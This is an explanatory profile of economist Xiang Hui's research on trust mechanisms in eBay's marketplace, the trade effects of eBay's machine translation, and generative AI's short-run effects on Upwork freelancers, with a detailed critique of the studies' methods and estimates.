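# Xiang Hui's career and research on online marketplaces and AI

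## Economics training and research on trust at eBay

Xiang Hui is an economist who studies how strangers come to trust each other in markets where they cannot easily check what they are buying. The Olin Business School at Washington University in St. Louis lists him as an associate professor of marketing. His early papers use records from eBay, the online marketplace, to measure what happens when a platform changes its rules on ratings, seller badges and refunds. People who follow the economics of AI read him for his later work on new technology. He measured how machine translation affected eBay exports, produced one of the first estimates of how generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) affected freelancers' work, and in 2026 co-wrote a theory of what limits society's gains from artificial general intelligence.

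Hui earned his PhD in economics at Ohio State University and then was a postdoc at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, according to an older biography reposted on the course-listing site Coursalytics. The journal record of *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) lists the authors' affiliations as Ohio State, eBay and Microsoft. Hui was at MIT when he and his coauthors circulated a first draft of *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2017), and he was still there for the February 2018 version. He had moved to Olin, where he began as an assistant professor, by April 30, 2018, the date on a draft of *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018).

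He is an associate editor of *Management Science* and *Decision Sciences* and sits on the editorial review board of *Marketing Science*, which gave him a service award in 2023. He won the Olin Award in 2025 and 2026, and the university provost's office recognized his research in 2025. He also won a best-paper prize at the 2017 Workshop on Information Systems and Economics and a best-poster prize at a 2016 business analytics conference.

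### One sale, two problems

The seller of a used camera on eBay may know that its shutter sticks in cold weather, while the buyer has only photographs to judge it by. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a trade knows more than the other about quality or intent.

This information gap causes two problems. The first is adverse selection, in which low-quality sellers stay in a market because buyers cannot tell them from good ones. George Akerlof described it in his 1970 article on the market for "lemons". Suppose half of the cameras on offer work and are worth $200, while the other half are faulty and worth $80. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $140. The owner of a faulty camera will gladly sell at that price, but the owner of a good one may decide to keep it, which leaves a worse mix on the site and lowers what buyers will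 pay next time. The second problem is moral hazard, which arises after the buyer has paid. The seller can wrap the camera properly and post it today, or drop it in an envelope next week. Because buyers cannot observe that effort when they choose a seller, they do not reward it, and the seller makes less of it.

Platforms fight both problems with ratings, refunds and certification, which gives a badge to sellers who meet a stated standard. To measure the effect of a new rule, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares changes in a market subject to the rule with changes in a similar market that isn't. This helps separate the rule's effect from that of Christmas or a recession, which would also show up in a simple before-and-after comparison. Suppose eBay tightens a rule for cameras but not for stamps. New camera sellers rise from 100 a month to 130, while new stamp sellers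 rise from 80 to 90. The estimated effect of the rule is 30 minus 10, or 20 more new camera sellers a month. This estimate depends on the assumption that the number of new camera sellers would also have risen by 10 without the rule.

eBay usually changes its rules for the whole site at once, which leaves no stamps. Hui and his co-authors get around this, where they can, by comparing the parts of the site that a rule hit hard with the parts that it hit lightly.

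### Ending retaliation, 2008

Maryam Saeedi, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, is Hui's most frequent collaborator on the eBay research. Their 2018 paper with Neel Sundaresan of Microsoft grew out of a chapter of her doctoral thesis. It examines a flaw in eBay's original feedback system, in which buyers and sellers rated each other and bad sellers used their ratings to threaten buyers. Hui and colleagues found that electronics sellers who received a negative or neutral rating gave the buyer one in return 37% of the time, compared with 0.04% for sellers who received a positive rating. These ratings mattered to buyers because many also sold on eBay and had a single score for both roles. eBay added anonymous star ratings in May 2007, but they did not stop the retaliation. In May 2008, eBay barred sellers from leaving negative or neutral feedback.

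Negative ratings of sellers fell by half, low star ratings by 19% and disputes by 17%, even though one would expect more complaints with the threat gone. Either sellers were behaving better (less moral hazard) or bad sellers were losing business (less adverse selection). The paper's main contribution is a way to separate the two effects.

The authors illustrate it with a market of two sellers. Before the change, seller A disappoints 10% of customers and makes 40% of sales, while seller B disappoints 5% and makes 60%, so 7% of all sales go wrong. Afterwards, A still disappoints 10% but makes only 20% of sales, while B disappoints 1% and makes 80%. Now 2.8% of sales go wrong, an improvement of 4.2 percentage points. If only quality had changed and market shares had stayed the same, the failure rate would have fallen to 4.6%. By this calculation, B's extra effort explains 57% of the improvement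 and the shift in sales explains 43%. But if only market shares had changed, the rate would have fallen to 6%, and the shift in sales would explain just 24%. The split depends on which change is calculated first, because B's improvement affects more sales once B is bigger.

The authors did the calculation both ways on the real data, comparing the three months before the change with the three months after. Reduced adverse selection explained 75–77% of the fall in low star ratings, 60–70% of the fall in complaints and 49–60% of the fall in negative or neutral feedback, which gives the paper's headline range of 49–77%. When they instead compared the results with a projection of each seller's earlier trend, the share was above 60% on every measure.

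Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied the same change with data collected from eBay's public pages and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their working paper, *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (2013), reports no increase in the number of sellers leaving; sellers preferred to behave better because they would have lost more by quitting. Part of the gap comes from the samples. Klein's team had been following its sellers for well over a year before the change, and sellers who last that long are less likely to quit than newcomers. The larger part comes from definitions, as Hui and colleagues also count bad sellers who shrink without leaving, since a professional who gives up on eBay may still come back to sell an old phone. When they applied their own method to the Klein team's data, they got 48–58%.

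That strengthens the finding but does not settle how to interpret it. Sellers who try harder also win customers, so some of the shift in sales that the method attributes to adverse selection came from effort, an interaction the authors acknowledge. They also had no unaffected group for comparison. eBay shortened the window for leaving feedback from 90 days to 60 at the same time, and the authors say they cannot rule out other causes. The disagreement seems to have been friendly, since the citation database Rankless lists a 2024 paper on online ratings by Hui, Klein and Stahl.

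### A harder badge, 2009

Besides ratings, eBay had a "Powerseller" badge for sellers with enough volume and at least 98% positive feedback. In September 2009 it replaced that with the stricter "eBay Top Rated Seller" badge, which required at least 100 transactions and $3,000 of sales over the previous year, and very few low ratings or disputes. The share of sellers with a badge dropped from about 10% to about 4%.

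*Raising the Bar* (*American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, 2023) examines how a stricter standard affects the mix of sellers. Hui and Saeedi wrote it with Giancarlo Spagnolo and Steven Tadelis, a Berkeley economist who had earlier helped devise the paper's measure of seller quality. That measure divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, so transactions that buyers don't rate lower the score. It is more informative than eBay's public score, on which the median seller had 100% positive feedback.

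In their 2019 draft, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues begin with a model of three types of seller: good, poor, and middling ones who could do good work if they made the effort. Under a lax standard, middling sellers earn a badge without trying. Only poor sellers lack one, so buyers assume that anyone without a badge is a poor seller. When the standard rises, middling sellers who will not make the effort lose their badges. If poor sellers' goods are worth $50 and middling sellers' goods $80, the price of an unbadged listing rises from $50 to somewhere between the two. The badge also becomes more valuable because only good work earns it. Selling on eBay therefore becomes more attractive for the best and worst sellers, and less attractive for many in the middle.

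To test this, the authors estimated what share of badged sellers in each of about 400 product categories would fail the new standard, using data from the month before it took effect. The share ranged from under 10% to as much as 50%. They then used difference-in-differences to compare heavily affected categories with lightly affected ones. A 10% larger drop in badged sellers led to 1.2% more new entrants over the first three months. That effect faded within a year, but the rise in entrants' average quality lasted. Of these entrants, 87% were existing eBay sellers moving into another category.

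Among sellers already in a category, only those who lost the badge and regained it within three months clearly improved. As the model predicts, sellers who lost the badge got relatively less for their goods, while those who kept it and those who had never had it got more.

In the American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), Hui described the result as more very good new sellers and, "somewhat surprisingly," more very bad ones. The evidence for the good ones is stronger. In the 2019 draft, the top two tenths of entrants were better after the change, and the difference was statistically significant. The estimates for the bottom tenths were consistent with Hui's description but could have been due to chance. Either way, the model implies that a platform that mostly needs adequate sellers should not set its standard too high. Hui gave the example of Uber,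 where "you don't need a superstar driver; people just need a ride."

In *From High Bar to Uneven Bars*, Hui, Liu and Zhang (2023) studied a field experiment in which a large marketplace added a middle tier that was easier to reach than its top badge and depended less on a long sales history. An earlier version of that work found that the new tier helped good sellers who were too new to have built a reputation.

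### Refunds alongside badges, 2010

In September 2010, eBay introduced Buyer Protection, a guarantee that pays buyers back after a bad sale. *Reputation and Regulations*, a 2016 paper by Hui, Saeedi, Zeqian Shen and Sundaresan, examines how this guarantee works together with badges, which help buyers avoid bad sales.

The badge raised sale prices by about 3% on eBay's American site. *Reputation and Regulations* found that this premium shrank once eBay promised refunds. The guarantee partly replaced the badge, since buyers who can get their money back have less reason to pay extra for a trusted seller. But it also put pressure on bad sellers that the badge alone had not. Sellers raised their quality, more of the low-quality ones left, and the paper estimates that total welfare rose by 2.9%.

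### What a badge should measure, 2016

By 2015 eBay thought its badge was unfair because a careful seller could lose it over a courier's delay or a grumpy customer, so from February 2016 it dropped most buyer opinions from the criteria. Sellers now had to keep cancellations and unresolved claims below 0.5% of transactions, and keep late deliveries, judged by parcel tracking, below 5%.

Hui studied the redesign with Meng Liu, a colleague at Washington University, and Ginger Zhe Jin of the University of Maryland, who according to her 2025 CV directed the Bureau of Economics at the Federal Trade Commission in 2016 and 2017. The trade-off is easy to state in the terms of their model. Under the old rule a seller earned the badge if

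effort + luck + buyers' opinions ≥ threshold

and the new rule removes the third term. Buyers' opinions hold real information about quality, but they also hold noise. With less noise, effort pays off more reliably, which should encourage sellers. It also lets them see exactly how much effort is enough.

In *Designing Quality Certificates*, Hui, Jin and Liu (2022) followed 380,978 sellers in 336 product categories from October 2014 to August 2016. They found that most sellers improved on what eBay now measured, but sellers who had been well inside the new limits let their performance slip toward those limits. The cleanest test compares sellers who already met the other criterion and had late-delivery rates between 4% and 6%, on either side of the limit. After the announcement, sellers who were just failing cut their late-delivery rates by about 0.45 percentage points relative to those who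 were just passing, and by a further 0.31 points once the rule took effect. The two groups showed no such gap on cancellations and claims, where both already met the standard.

The authors compared sales of identical products in the same week and found that badged sellers charged 1.5% more than others before the redesign and 1.8% more after it. The published version, Hui, Jin and Liu (2025), adds that buyers valued the badge more, and were more likely to buy on eBay again, in categories where the new measures tracked what customers reported. Few buyers would have looked for the missing information elsewhere, because fewer than 1% ever opened a seller's profile page.

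The redesign may have hurt small sellers. In categories with harsher customers, sales became more concentrated in large sellers, with the standard index of concentration rising by about 8% relative to other categories. Small sellers' share of sales there also fell, but by too little to distinguish from chance. In a 2026 interview with Sifat and Alam, *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, the authors propose certifying individual listings instead of whole sellers, so that a small shop can earn trust on one product without a long sales record. They also advise platforms to expect sellers to aim for whatever the badge measures, to watch for decline in everything else, and to change the criteria when it appears.

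### What one platform's records can show about welfare

eBay's internal data are unusually good for this kind of work. They cover complaints and claims that the public never sees, and they show whether a buyer came back, which is a useful clue about the many people who are disappointed and say nothing. After the 2008 feedback change, for instance, the chance that a buyer would buy nothing more within six months fell by about five percentage points, and by about ten when Hui and colleagues followed the same buyers over time.

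Welfare in the economist's sense, the combined gains to buyers and sellers after costs, is harder to measure. A sales record shows only the price, not the most that a buyer would have paid, so any figure for buyers' gains needs a model or a rule of thumb. For the stricter badge of 2009, Hui and colleagues offer a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate that consumers gained about 2% on average. Most of that gain was in markets with more complaints, according to the AEA summary of the published paper. The estimate should not be used to rank the badge against Buyer Protection, because it covers only consumers, while the 2.9% figure for Buyer Protection includes everyone.

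The data don't include sellers' costs. If the 2016 redesign made thousands of shops post their parcels faster, somebody paid for the extra staff or the earlier trips to the post office, and Hui and colleagues say they can conclude little about overall welfare without those costs. They leave open whether concentration raises or lowers welfare, since large sellers may be able to provide good service at lower cost. eBay's records also don't show what sellers do on other sites. A seller who disappears from the records may have gone out of business or may be doing well on Amazon, and these outcomes have very different effects on welfare.

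## Machine translation and small exporters, 2015 to 2019

Badges and refunds help a buyer decide whether to trust a seller, but they don't help a buyer in Mexico if the seller ships only within the United States, or if the listing is in English and the buyer reads Spanish. From about 2015, Hui studied these shipping and language barriers, again using eBay's records. He wrote a paper on shipping, *Facilitating inclusive global trade* (Hui, 2020), on his own. He wrote one on machine translation, *Does machine translation affect international trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019), with Meng Liu and Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT. The translation paper was his first measurement of AI's economic effects. It is also cited far more often, with 199 citations listed on Washington University's research pages, compared with 14 for the shipping paper.

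### An experiment in shipping

American sellers on eBay choose whether to offer an item to buyers abroad. Those who do have to work out customs forms, import charges and foreign delivery. eBay's Global Shipping Program took most of this off their hands. The seller posted the parcel to a center in Kentucky, where another company checked it, prepared the customs forms, passed on import charges that the buyer had prepaid, and sent it abroad with tracking and insurance. According to a World Bank blog post on an early draft of Hui's paper, sellers used the program free and buyers paid no more than before. The program started with 18 destinations in 2013 and had 42 by the end of that year. (eBay later announced a successor, due to take over by July 2023.)

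Before opening the program to all its American customers, eBay used emails and banner ads to invite a random 20% of active users to enroll early. The other users gave Hui an untouched comparison group, which most of his eBay studies lacked.

Exports rose by 2.7% among the sellers eBay invited. They had been exporting $165 each on average, so the gain was about $4.50 a seller. That figure includes sellers who ignored the invitation, so the effect on those who enrolled was presumably larger. eBay's total exports from the United States rose by 1.27%.

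In the draft, most of the gain came from smaller sellers. In the published paper, Hui attributes all of it to smaller sellers who were new to exporting or were reaching a new country. The gain was larger for distant countries and for goods that vary from one item to the next. He concludes that the program worked by cutting the cost of starting to export. Frequent exporters already knew the forms, but occasional sellers may never have thought exporting was worth the trouble.

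The World Bank post welcomed the randomized test, which is rare in the field, but criticized the draft for omitting the number of sellers, the share who enrolled and any check that the two groups were similar at the start. It also showed how hard such a small effect is to detect. On illustrative assumptions about how much exports vary, a trial with 10,000 firms in each group would have a 15% chance of detecting a 2.7% rise, and a trial with 100,000 in each group would have an 85% chance. Few export programs outside a platform like eBay reach that many firms.

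### What eBay changed in 2014

In 2014 eBay began replacing outside translation software with its own system, eBay Machine Translation, which translated shoppers' searches and translated listing titles into their language. When eBay launched the system in Russia, it explained that shoppers there could search in Cyrillic and get matches from the English-language inventory. In Spanish-speaking Latin America, eBay introduced search translation in May 2014 and title translation later.

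Bing Translator had translated the titles until then, so the study measures the effect of improving machine translation, not introducing it. The improvement was moderate. Expert reviewers accepted 90% of the new system's Spanish titles, up from 82%, according to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*. The English-to-Spanish score on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a machine's output matches a human translation, rose from 41.01 to 45.24.

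AI was improving quickly, but national productivity figures showed little sign of it. Brynjolfsson's explanation was that firms usually have to reorganize before they benefit from a new technology, which can take years. Hui and his coauthors chose translation because a website can switch to a better translation system with little reorganization. Hui told Greenbaum (2019), in *Olin research*, that they wanted to study the question on "a friction-free platform." eBay did have frictions, as his own papers on retaliation and bad sellers had shown, but sellers did not have to retrain anyone or buy anything to use the new system.

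### Two estimates, 17.5% and 10.9%

The working paper *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) used an ordinary difference-in-differences. It compared the growth of American eBay exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America with the growth of those to other countries over the six months before and after May 2014. The number of items sold rose by 17.5% relative to the other countries. Revenue rose less, by 13.1%, because average prices fell slightly. The authors suggest that more American sellers were competing for the same buyers, and conclude that buyers gained more than sellers did. Compared with American exports outside eBay, revenue rose by 11.8%.

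A comparison between countries includes the effects of anything else that changed for eBay in Latin America that spring, not just translation. Advertising is the most obvious alternative explanation, so Hui and his coauthors checked whether new buyers were registering faster there than elsewhere. They found no significant difference, but the estimate is so imprecise that it is also consistent with a 20% rise. The results also depend on the comparison country. Measured against Brazil alone, exports rose by 20.3% over six months and by 55.3% over twelve. Better translation of titles can hardly explain a jump of that size, and events in Brazil probably explain much of it.

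In the published version, the authors instead mainly compared listings with longer and shorter titles. Long titles are harder to read in a foreign language, so better translation should help them more, whereas an advertising campaign should lift both about equally. They found that exports grew 1.06% more for each additional word in the title. By that estimate, a listing with a 15-word title should have gained about 10.6 percentage points more than one with a five-word title. The headline figure of 10.9% appears to be the gain per word multiplied by the average title length of just over ten words.

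The two figures measure different things. The 17.5% starts in May 2014 and covers search and title translation together. The 10.9% covers title translation and leaves out any benefit that all listings shared regardless of length. The authors kept the larger figure as a check in the article's online appendix (2019). The 6.6-point difference between the figures does not isolate the effect of search translation, because the method changed as well.

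The title method makes its own assumption, that a title with no words would have gained nothing. An earlier version of the test in the working paper gives this some support, since the estimated gain for such a title was 5.4% and was not distinguishable from zero.

The gains also took several months to appear. In the working paper's month-by-month estimates, exports were only about 5% higher in each of the first four months, again too little to distinguish from zero. They were about 15% higher in the fifth month and 28% higher in the twelfth. The authors attribute the delay to sellers, who did not start listing more goods for international buyers until after three months. The monthly estimates average about 9% over the first six months, closer to the published figure than to the working paper's headline estimate.

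eBay introduced the system in two other places, and the authors used both as checks. In July 2014 it began translating British and Irish listings for buyers in France, Italy and Spain. Exports there rose by 13.9% in the comparison between countries, and by 0.8% per word in the comparison between titles. The Russian launch, in January 2014, is weaker evidence because the annexation of Crimea and international sanctions followed within months. Exports to Russia rose by 17.1% relative to those from non-English-speaking countries, but the effect was no longer significant when the authors compared them with trade outside eBay. In the working paper they say they are skeptical of their own overall estimate for Russia.

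### Which goods and which buyers

If translation was the cause, sales should have grown most where language had been the biggest obstacle. The authors set this out in a small model. A foreign buyer is willing to pay *w* for an item priced at *p*, and puts up with some trouble *s* in searching for it and making sense of the listing. The buyer goes ahead only if

*w* − *p* − *s* > 0

and better translation makes *s* smaller. Suppose a buyer would pay $12 for a $10 toy and $240 for a $200 coat, and that working out either listing in English is worth $3 of trouble. The buyer gives up on the toy, which leaves only $2 to gain, and still buys the coat. Better translation should therefore raise sales of cheap goods more than sales of expensive ones. It should also do more for goods that need a lot of description, and for buyers who are not used to the site.

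The working paper's results agree with all of these predictions. The authors separated standardized products, such as phones and books, from varied ones, such as antiques and clothing, by checking whether eBay had given the item a catalog number. Exports rose by 18.7% for varied goods and 12.5% for standardized ones, and by 19.3% for items under $10 and 13.4% for items at $200 or more. Purchases rose by 11.5% among buyers who had spent at least $2,500 on eBay in the previous year and by 17.6% among everyone else. The online appendix shows the same patterns measured by title length. These patterns are perhaps the best evidence in the study, since a rival explanation would have to account for growth in cheap, varied goods with long titles and in purchases by inexperienced buyers.

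### A world 26% smaller

The authors compared the working paper's 13.1% rise in revenue to the effect of a 37.3% cut in the distance between two countries. An earlier study of eBay by Lendle and colleagues (2016) had estimated that a 10% cut in distance would raise trade revenue by 3.51%, and the 13.1% rise is 3.73 times as large. The authors also compared the rise with Hui's estimate that removing the paperwork and logistics of exporting had raised export revenue on eBay by 12.3% in 2013.

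The 37% figure had become 26% by the time of publication. Brynjolfsson told MIT News that the 10.9% rise was equivalent to "making the world 26 percent smaller" for the goods in the study, but the same conversion applied to 10.9% would give 31%. The lower number seems to come from revenue instead of the quantity sold. In the online appendix, revenue rose by 0.89% per word, or about 9.2% for an average title, and dividing 9.2 by 3.51 gives about 2.6, which corresponds to 26%.

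The comparison gives a sense of scale, but its conversion from percentage gain to miles applies to eBay and assumes that the effect of distance grows linearly. Distance is a bigger obstacle in ordinary trade, so the same percentage gain there would equal a smaller reduction in distance.

### From eBay to trade in general

Hui and his coauthors argue that their result shows language to be a serious barrier even on a platform that has already removed many others. That conclusion is fair for small purchases by individuals but less clear for the rest of trade. According to the working paper, eBay accounts for only 1.38% of American exports in the categories it covers. An importer negotiating for a container of machine parts can hire an interpreter for a small fraction of the order's price, which isn't practical for someone buying a $10 toy on eBay. They also found smaller gains for expensive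 goods.

eBay's other services may also have made the gains possible. The site already had ratings, a refund guarantee and a shipping program when the new translator arrived. A clearer title on a site with none of these might have sold less.

The records also don't show what buyers would have done otherwise. Some of the new sales may have replaced purchases from shops in Mexico City or other websites, in which case exports on eBay rose by more than trade as a whole. Hui and his coauthors seem to have become more careful about this. In the working paper, they wrote that machine translation had made "the world" smaller and more connected. In the later text that Greenbaum quotes, they wrote that the improved system made "the eBay world significantly more connected." Brynjolfsson also warned against generalizing from translation to other uses of AI, most of which require the firms that adopt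 them to change far more.

eBay supplied the data, so other researchers would need the company's cooperation to repeat the analysis. The working paper also carries a one-sentence disclosure of a financial relationship, which refers readers to a separate page for the details. Neither fact is a reason to reject the results, but both are worth knowing about a study that reflects well on the company's own product.

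Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou later cited the eBay study in their paper on Upwork freelancers to show that AI may lower translators' earnings while raising trade for small businesses. The study only partly supports the claim about small businesses, because it broke down the gains by product and buyer but not by seller size. Hui's direct evidence that small sellers benefit when exporting gets easier comes from the shipping experiment.

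## Generative AI and freelancers on Upwork, 2023 to 2026

Hui's eBay study measured how better machine translation affected buyers and sellers, but not how it affected translators. In 2023 he turned to studying workers, with two new co-authors. Oren Reshef was an assistant professor of strategy at Olin, and Luofeng Zhou was at New York University's Stern School of Business. They studied Upwork, an online labor market where clients hire freelancers for short, usually remote jobs.

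OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Hui told Koziatek (2023), in *Study*, that it was "like a bomb going off." Reshef said nobody could know what AI would be like in ten years, so the team set out to "see empirically what the direct effect is in the very short run." They expected to find it first among freelancers, because a client can try a chatbot instead of a freelancer on the next job, while an employer is bound by contracts and has staff who also do other work, such as answering email and going to meetings. "There is little friction in this marketplace," Hui said. He had made a similar point about eBay four years earlier.

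The first draft of *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) is dated July 31, 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. *Organization Science* published the final version (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) in November 2024. The main results for writers are the same in both, to the third decimal place. The draft estimated that designers, image editors and artists lost 3.7% of their jobs and 9.4% of their earnings, while the published figures are 2.1% and 5.2%, from a sample about a third smaller. The authors had already used the lower figures in a VoxEU column, but Koziatek's article on Olin's website still gives the higher ones.

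### Comparing writers with other freelancers

In April 2023 the authors downloaded the Upwork profiles they could find by search, including each freelancer's work history. They kept about 80,000 people who worked in a single occupation and added up each person's new jobs and earnings for every month from January 2022 through April 2023. The average freelancer started about one job every three months and earned $181 a month on the site.

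They then used difference-in-differences to compare writers, proofreaders and copy editors with freelancers in less affected occupations, before and after ChatGPT. Earlier research had ranked writing among the five occupations most exposed to the technology. Google searches pointed the same way, since people combined "GPT" with "writing" far more often than with any other kind of work on Upwork. The equation is

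outcome = β × (affected occupation, after release) + track record + freelancer effect + month effect + error

and β is the estimate. The freelancer effect removes lasting differences between people, such as talent, and the month effect removes ups and downs that everyone shared. The track record covers past earnings, past jobs and average rating, all of which change over time.

A slump in demand for writing in late 2022 could have produced the same result without any help from ChatGPT. The authors therefore ran a second test on image work, using the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and Midjourney in July. The date and the workers are different, and an image generator is unlikely to affect a bookkeeper, which makes the comparison group cleaner. Hui and colleagues reported these changes relative to less affected occupations:

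| | Writing | Image work |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per month | −2.0% | −2.1% |
| Earnings per month | −5.2% | −5.2% |
| Chance of starting any job in a month | −1.2 points | −1.4 points |
| Jobs, in months with work | −4.7% | −1.8%* |
| Earnings, in months with work | −5.1%* | −2.8%* |

*Not distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level.

The affected and unaffected groups had followed similar trends before each release, and the gap between them widened over the following months. To rule out seasonal swings, the authors also compared the affected freelancers with their own results in the same months a year earlier. Earnings fell by more in this comparison, by 9.5% for writing and 17.0% for image work.

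The earnings result is less robust than the jobs result. Without the track-record variables, earnings fall by 3.5% for writers and 2.2% for image work, and neither fall is statistically significant. Both falls in jobs remain significant. It isn't obvious which version is better, because past earnings and past jobs help make freelancers comparable, but after the release they also reflect work already lost to AI.

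### Many months with no work

In 82% of the monthly records in the writing sample, the freelancer started no job. Economists often use logarithms because a change in a logarithm is roughly a percentage change, but zero has no logarithm. The authors used a common substitute, the inverse hyperbolic sine (asinh), which equals zero at zero and behaves like a logarithm for large numbers, and read the results as percentages.

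Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, showed that this reading is unsafe. No percentage describes a move from $0 to $100. The substitute gives the move a size anyway, and that size depends on the unit of money: 5.3 if the researcher counts in dollars and 9.9 if the researcher counts in cents. By their rule, switching from dollars to cents changes an estimate by about 4.6 times the effect on the chance of having any work. For writers that chance fell by 1.2 points, so the 5.2% fall in earnings would become about 10.7% in cents. (This is a calculation from the published figures, not one that Hui and his co-authors report.)

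The 2.0% fall in jobs has a related problem. For someone who starts either one job or none in a month, asinh is close to a simple count. The estimate therefore means roughly two fewer jobs a month for every 100 freelancers. Since 100 freelancers in the sample started about 35 jobs a month, that is a drop of around 6%. Chen and Roth suggest Poisson regression, which estimates the change in the average and can handle zeros. Hui and colleagues ran one as a check in their appendix, and its coefficient implies that writers lost about 14% of their jobs, with a margin of error from roughly 4% to 24%. The same check for image work gives about 5%, but that estimate is too imprecise to be of much use.

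The evidence that writers lost work is good, and the well-known 2% figure is probably too low. The paper's estimate that Upwork could lose about $34 million a year in revenue if AI could replace every kind of job on the site is best ignored, because it treats the 5.2% as a true percentage.

### Did the best freelancers lose most?

One hypothesis, Reshef told Koziatek, was that the most experienced freelancers would be best protected. The authors tested it with six measures of quality: past jobs, past earnings, the skill level past clients asked for, Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, hourly rate, and success rate. Better freelancers did not clearly lose fewer jobs by any measure. Among writers, they lost significantly more jobs by five of the six measures, and in image work by three.

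The pattern is fairly consistent, but the authors overstated its size by a factor of about 100. They wrote that each 1% of additional past earnings brought a further 0.5% loss of jobs for writers. The coefficient behind that sentence is −0.005, and past earnings are on the asinh scale too, so a further 0.5% loss corresponds to multiplying past earnings by about 2.7. For a freelancer with twice the past earnings, the coefficient implies an additional 0.35% loss of jobs, while the published sentence, taken literally, would imply 35%.

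The full estimate for writers is

change in jobs = 0.008 − 0.005 × asinh(past earnings)

which gives a loss of about 3% for a writer who had earned $1,000 on Upwork and about 5% for one who had earned $50,000. The equivalent figures for image work are about 3% and 7%. The authors report none of these four numbers, which follow from their coefficients.

Even this modest gap may come partly from the months in which freelancers started no jobs. Suppose ChatGPT takes one job in ten from every freelancer. A writer who used to start a job in 10% of months now does so in 9%, and one who used to start a job in 60% of months now does so in 54%. On the asinh scale, the first loss is about 0.9% and the second about 5.3%, although both writers lost the same share of work. Freelancers with high past earnings, badges and good success rates are mostly the busy ones, so they would seem to suffer more even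 if everyone lost the same share of work. A Poisson regression that separated freelancers by quality would help settle this, but the paper does not include one.

The 2023 draft gives further reason for caution. In it, writers with above-median past earnings lost an additional 1.2% of jobs, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Hui and colleagues found no significant difference by average client rating or years on the platform.

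Hui and his coauthors offer several explanations for why top freelancers might lose more, but could not distinguish between them. Top freelancers may do different kinds of work that AI can replace more easily. Weaker freelancers may gain more from using AI, as experiments in other workplaces had found. Top freelancers also charged more and did not cut their prices much after the release, which would hurt them if clients now had a cheap alternative.

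In the abstract they call this "suggestive evidence," and in 2023 Reshef and Hui told Koziatek that it was not definitive. Hui was much firmer in *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. He said that "top-performing freelancers are seeing the largest setbacks" and that high-quality freelancers were "losing out more than anyone else," and he repeated the mistaken 1% figure. Their policy article for Brookings, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, also presents the result as a finding, without the word "suggestive." The abstract's wording is more accurate, because the results are reasonable evidence that a strong record did not protect freelancers but weak evidence that it made things worse for them.

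### What the Upwork records leave out

The study's profile data were collected once, in April 2023. Anyone who had closed an account by then is missing, including any writers who gave up because of ChatGPT, so the study may understate the damage. A writer who had switched to marketing by April would count as a marketer even for work done before the switch.

They also had no records of work outside Upwork. They cite earlier research finding that few freelancers use several platforms at once, which makes it less likely that the lost jobs moved elsewhere. They could not observe who was using AI, or separate a fall in client demand from a change in how many freelancers were looking for work.

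ChatGPT can also help or replace programmers, translators and assistants, who are in the comparison group. If ChatGPT reduced their work too, the true loss for writers is larger than the estimate, so the authors describe their figures as a lower bound. But if it brought some of them more work, the estimate is too high.

The data stop five months after ChatGPT's release. In the Brookings article, the authors expect the losses to continue and perhaps accelerate. They note that freelancers usually have no unemployment insurance or employer pension, and they call for retraining, updated labor protections and wider access to AI tools. In the VoxEU column, they argue that employers are better placed than workers to gain from AI. That may well be true, but the study has no data on what clients saved. Reshef told Koziatek that the technology had "numerous benefits" that the research did not cover.

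### Other studies of online labor markets

Studies of job postings avoid one of these problems, because a posting shows what a client wanted whether or not anyone took the job. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found larger effects than Hui's headline numbers. According to the summary of their results in Hasan's *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), clients were posting 21% fewer jobs in easily automated fields such as writing and coding eight months after ChatGPT came out, measured against jobs that rely more on manual skills. Postings for image creation fell by 17% after the image generators arrived. These figures are closer to the 14% from the Poisson check than to 2%, although a fall in postings need not mean an equal fall in hiring.

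In the most direct follow-up, *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026), Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the UCLA Anderson School of Management followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each field by how much of its work a language model could speed up, then compared translation, the most exposed field, with unexposed ones. After ChatGPT's release, contracts per freelancer fell by about 7.0% more in translation than in unexposed fields, and by 9.6% more in the final year. The decline that Hui and his co-authors had found over five months was still growing after three years.

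Siddiq and Zhang also tested whether clients now choose freelancers differently. For each quarter, they built a model that uses a freelancer's self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate to predict how many contracts the freelancer will win. They then divided each prediction among these four factors by averaging how much it changes when each factor is added to the model. In the most exposed field, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8%, while that of the hourly rate rose by 1.1%. In the final year, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

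The four contributions have to add up to predicted demand, so when demand falls by 7%, their total must also fall by about 7%, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. The 7.8% fall for credentials therefore does not mean that clients care 7.8% less about them. A profile also reveals a freelancer's occupation, and the word "translator" will predict fewer contracts once translation work becomes scarce, even if clients value a good translator's degree as much as ever. The rise in the contribution of price is stronger evidence that clients' priorities changed because it goes against the overall decline, although it had begun to shift slightly before ChatGPT.

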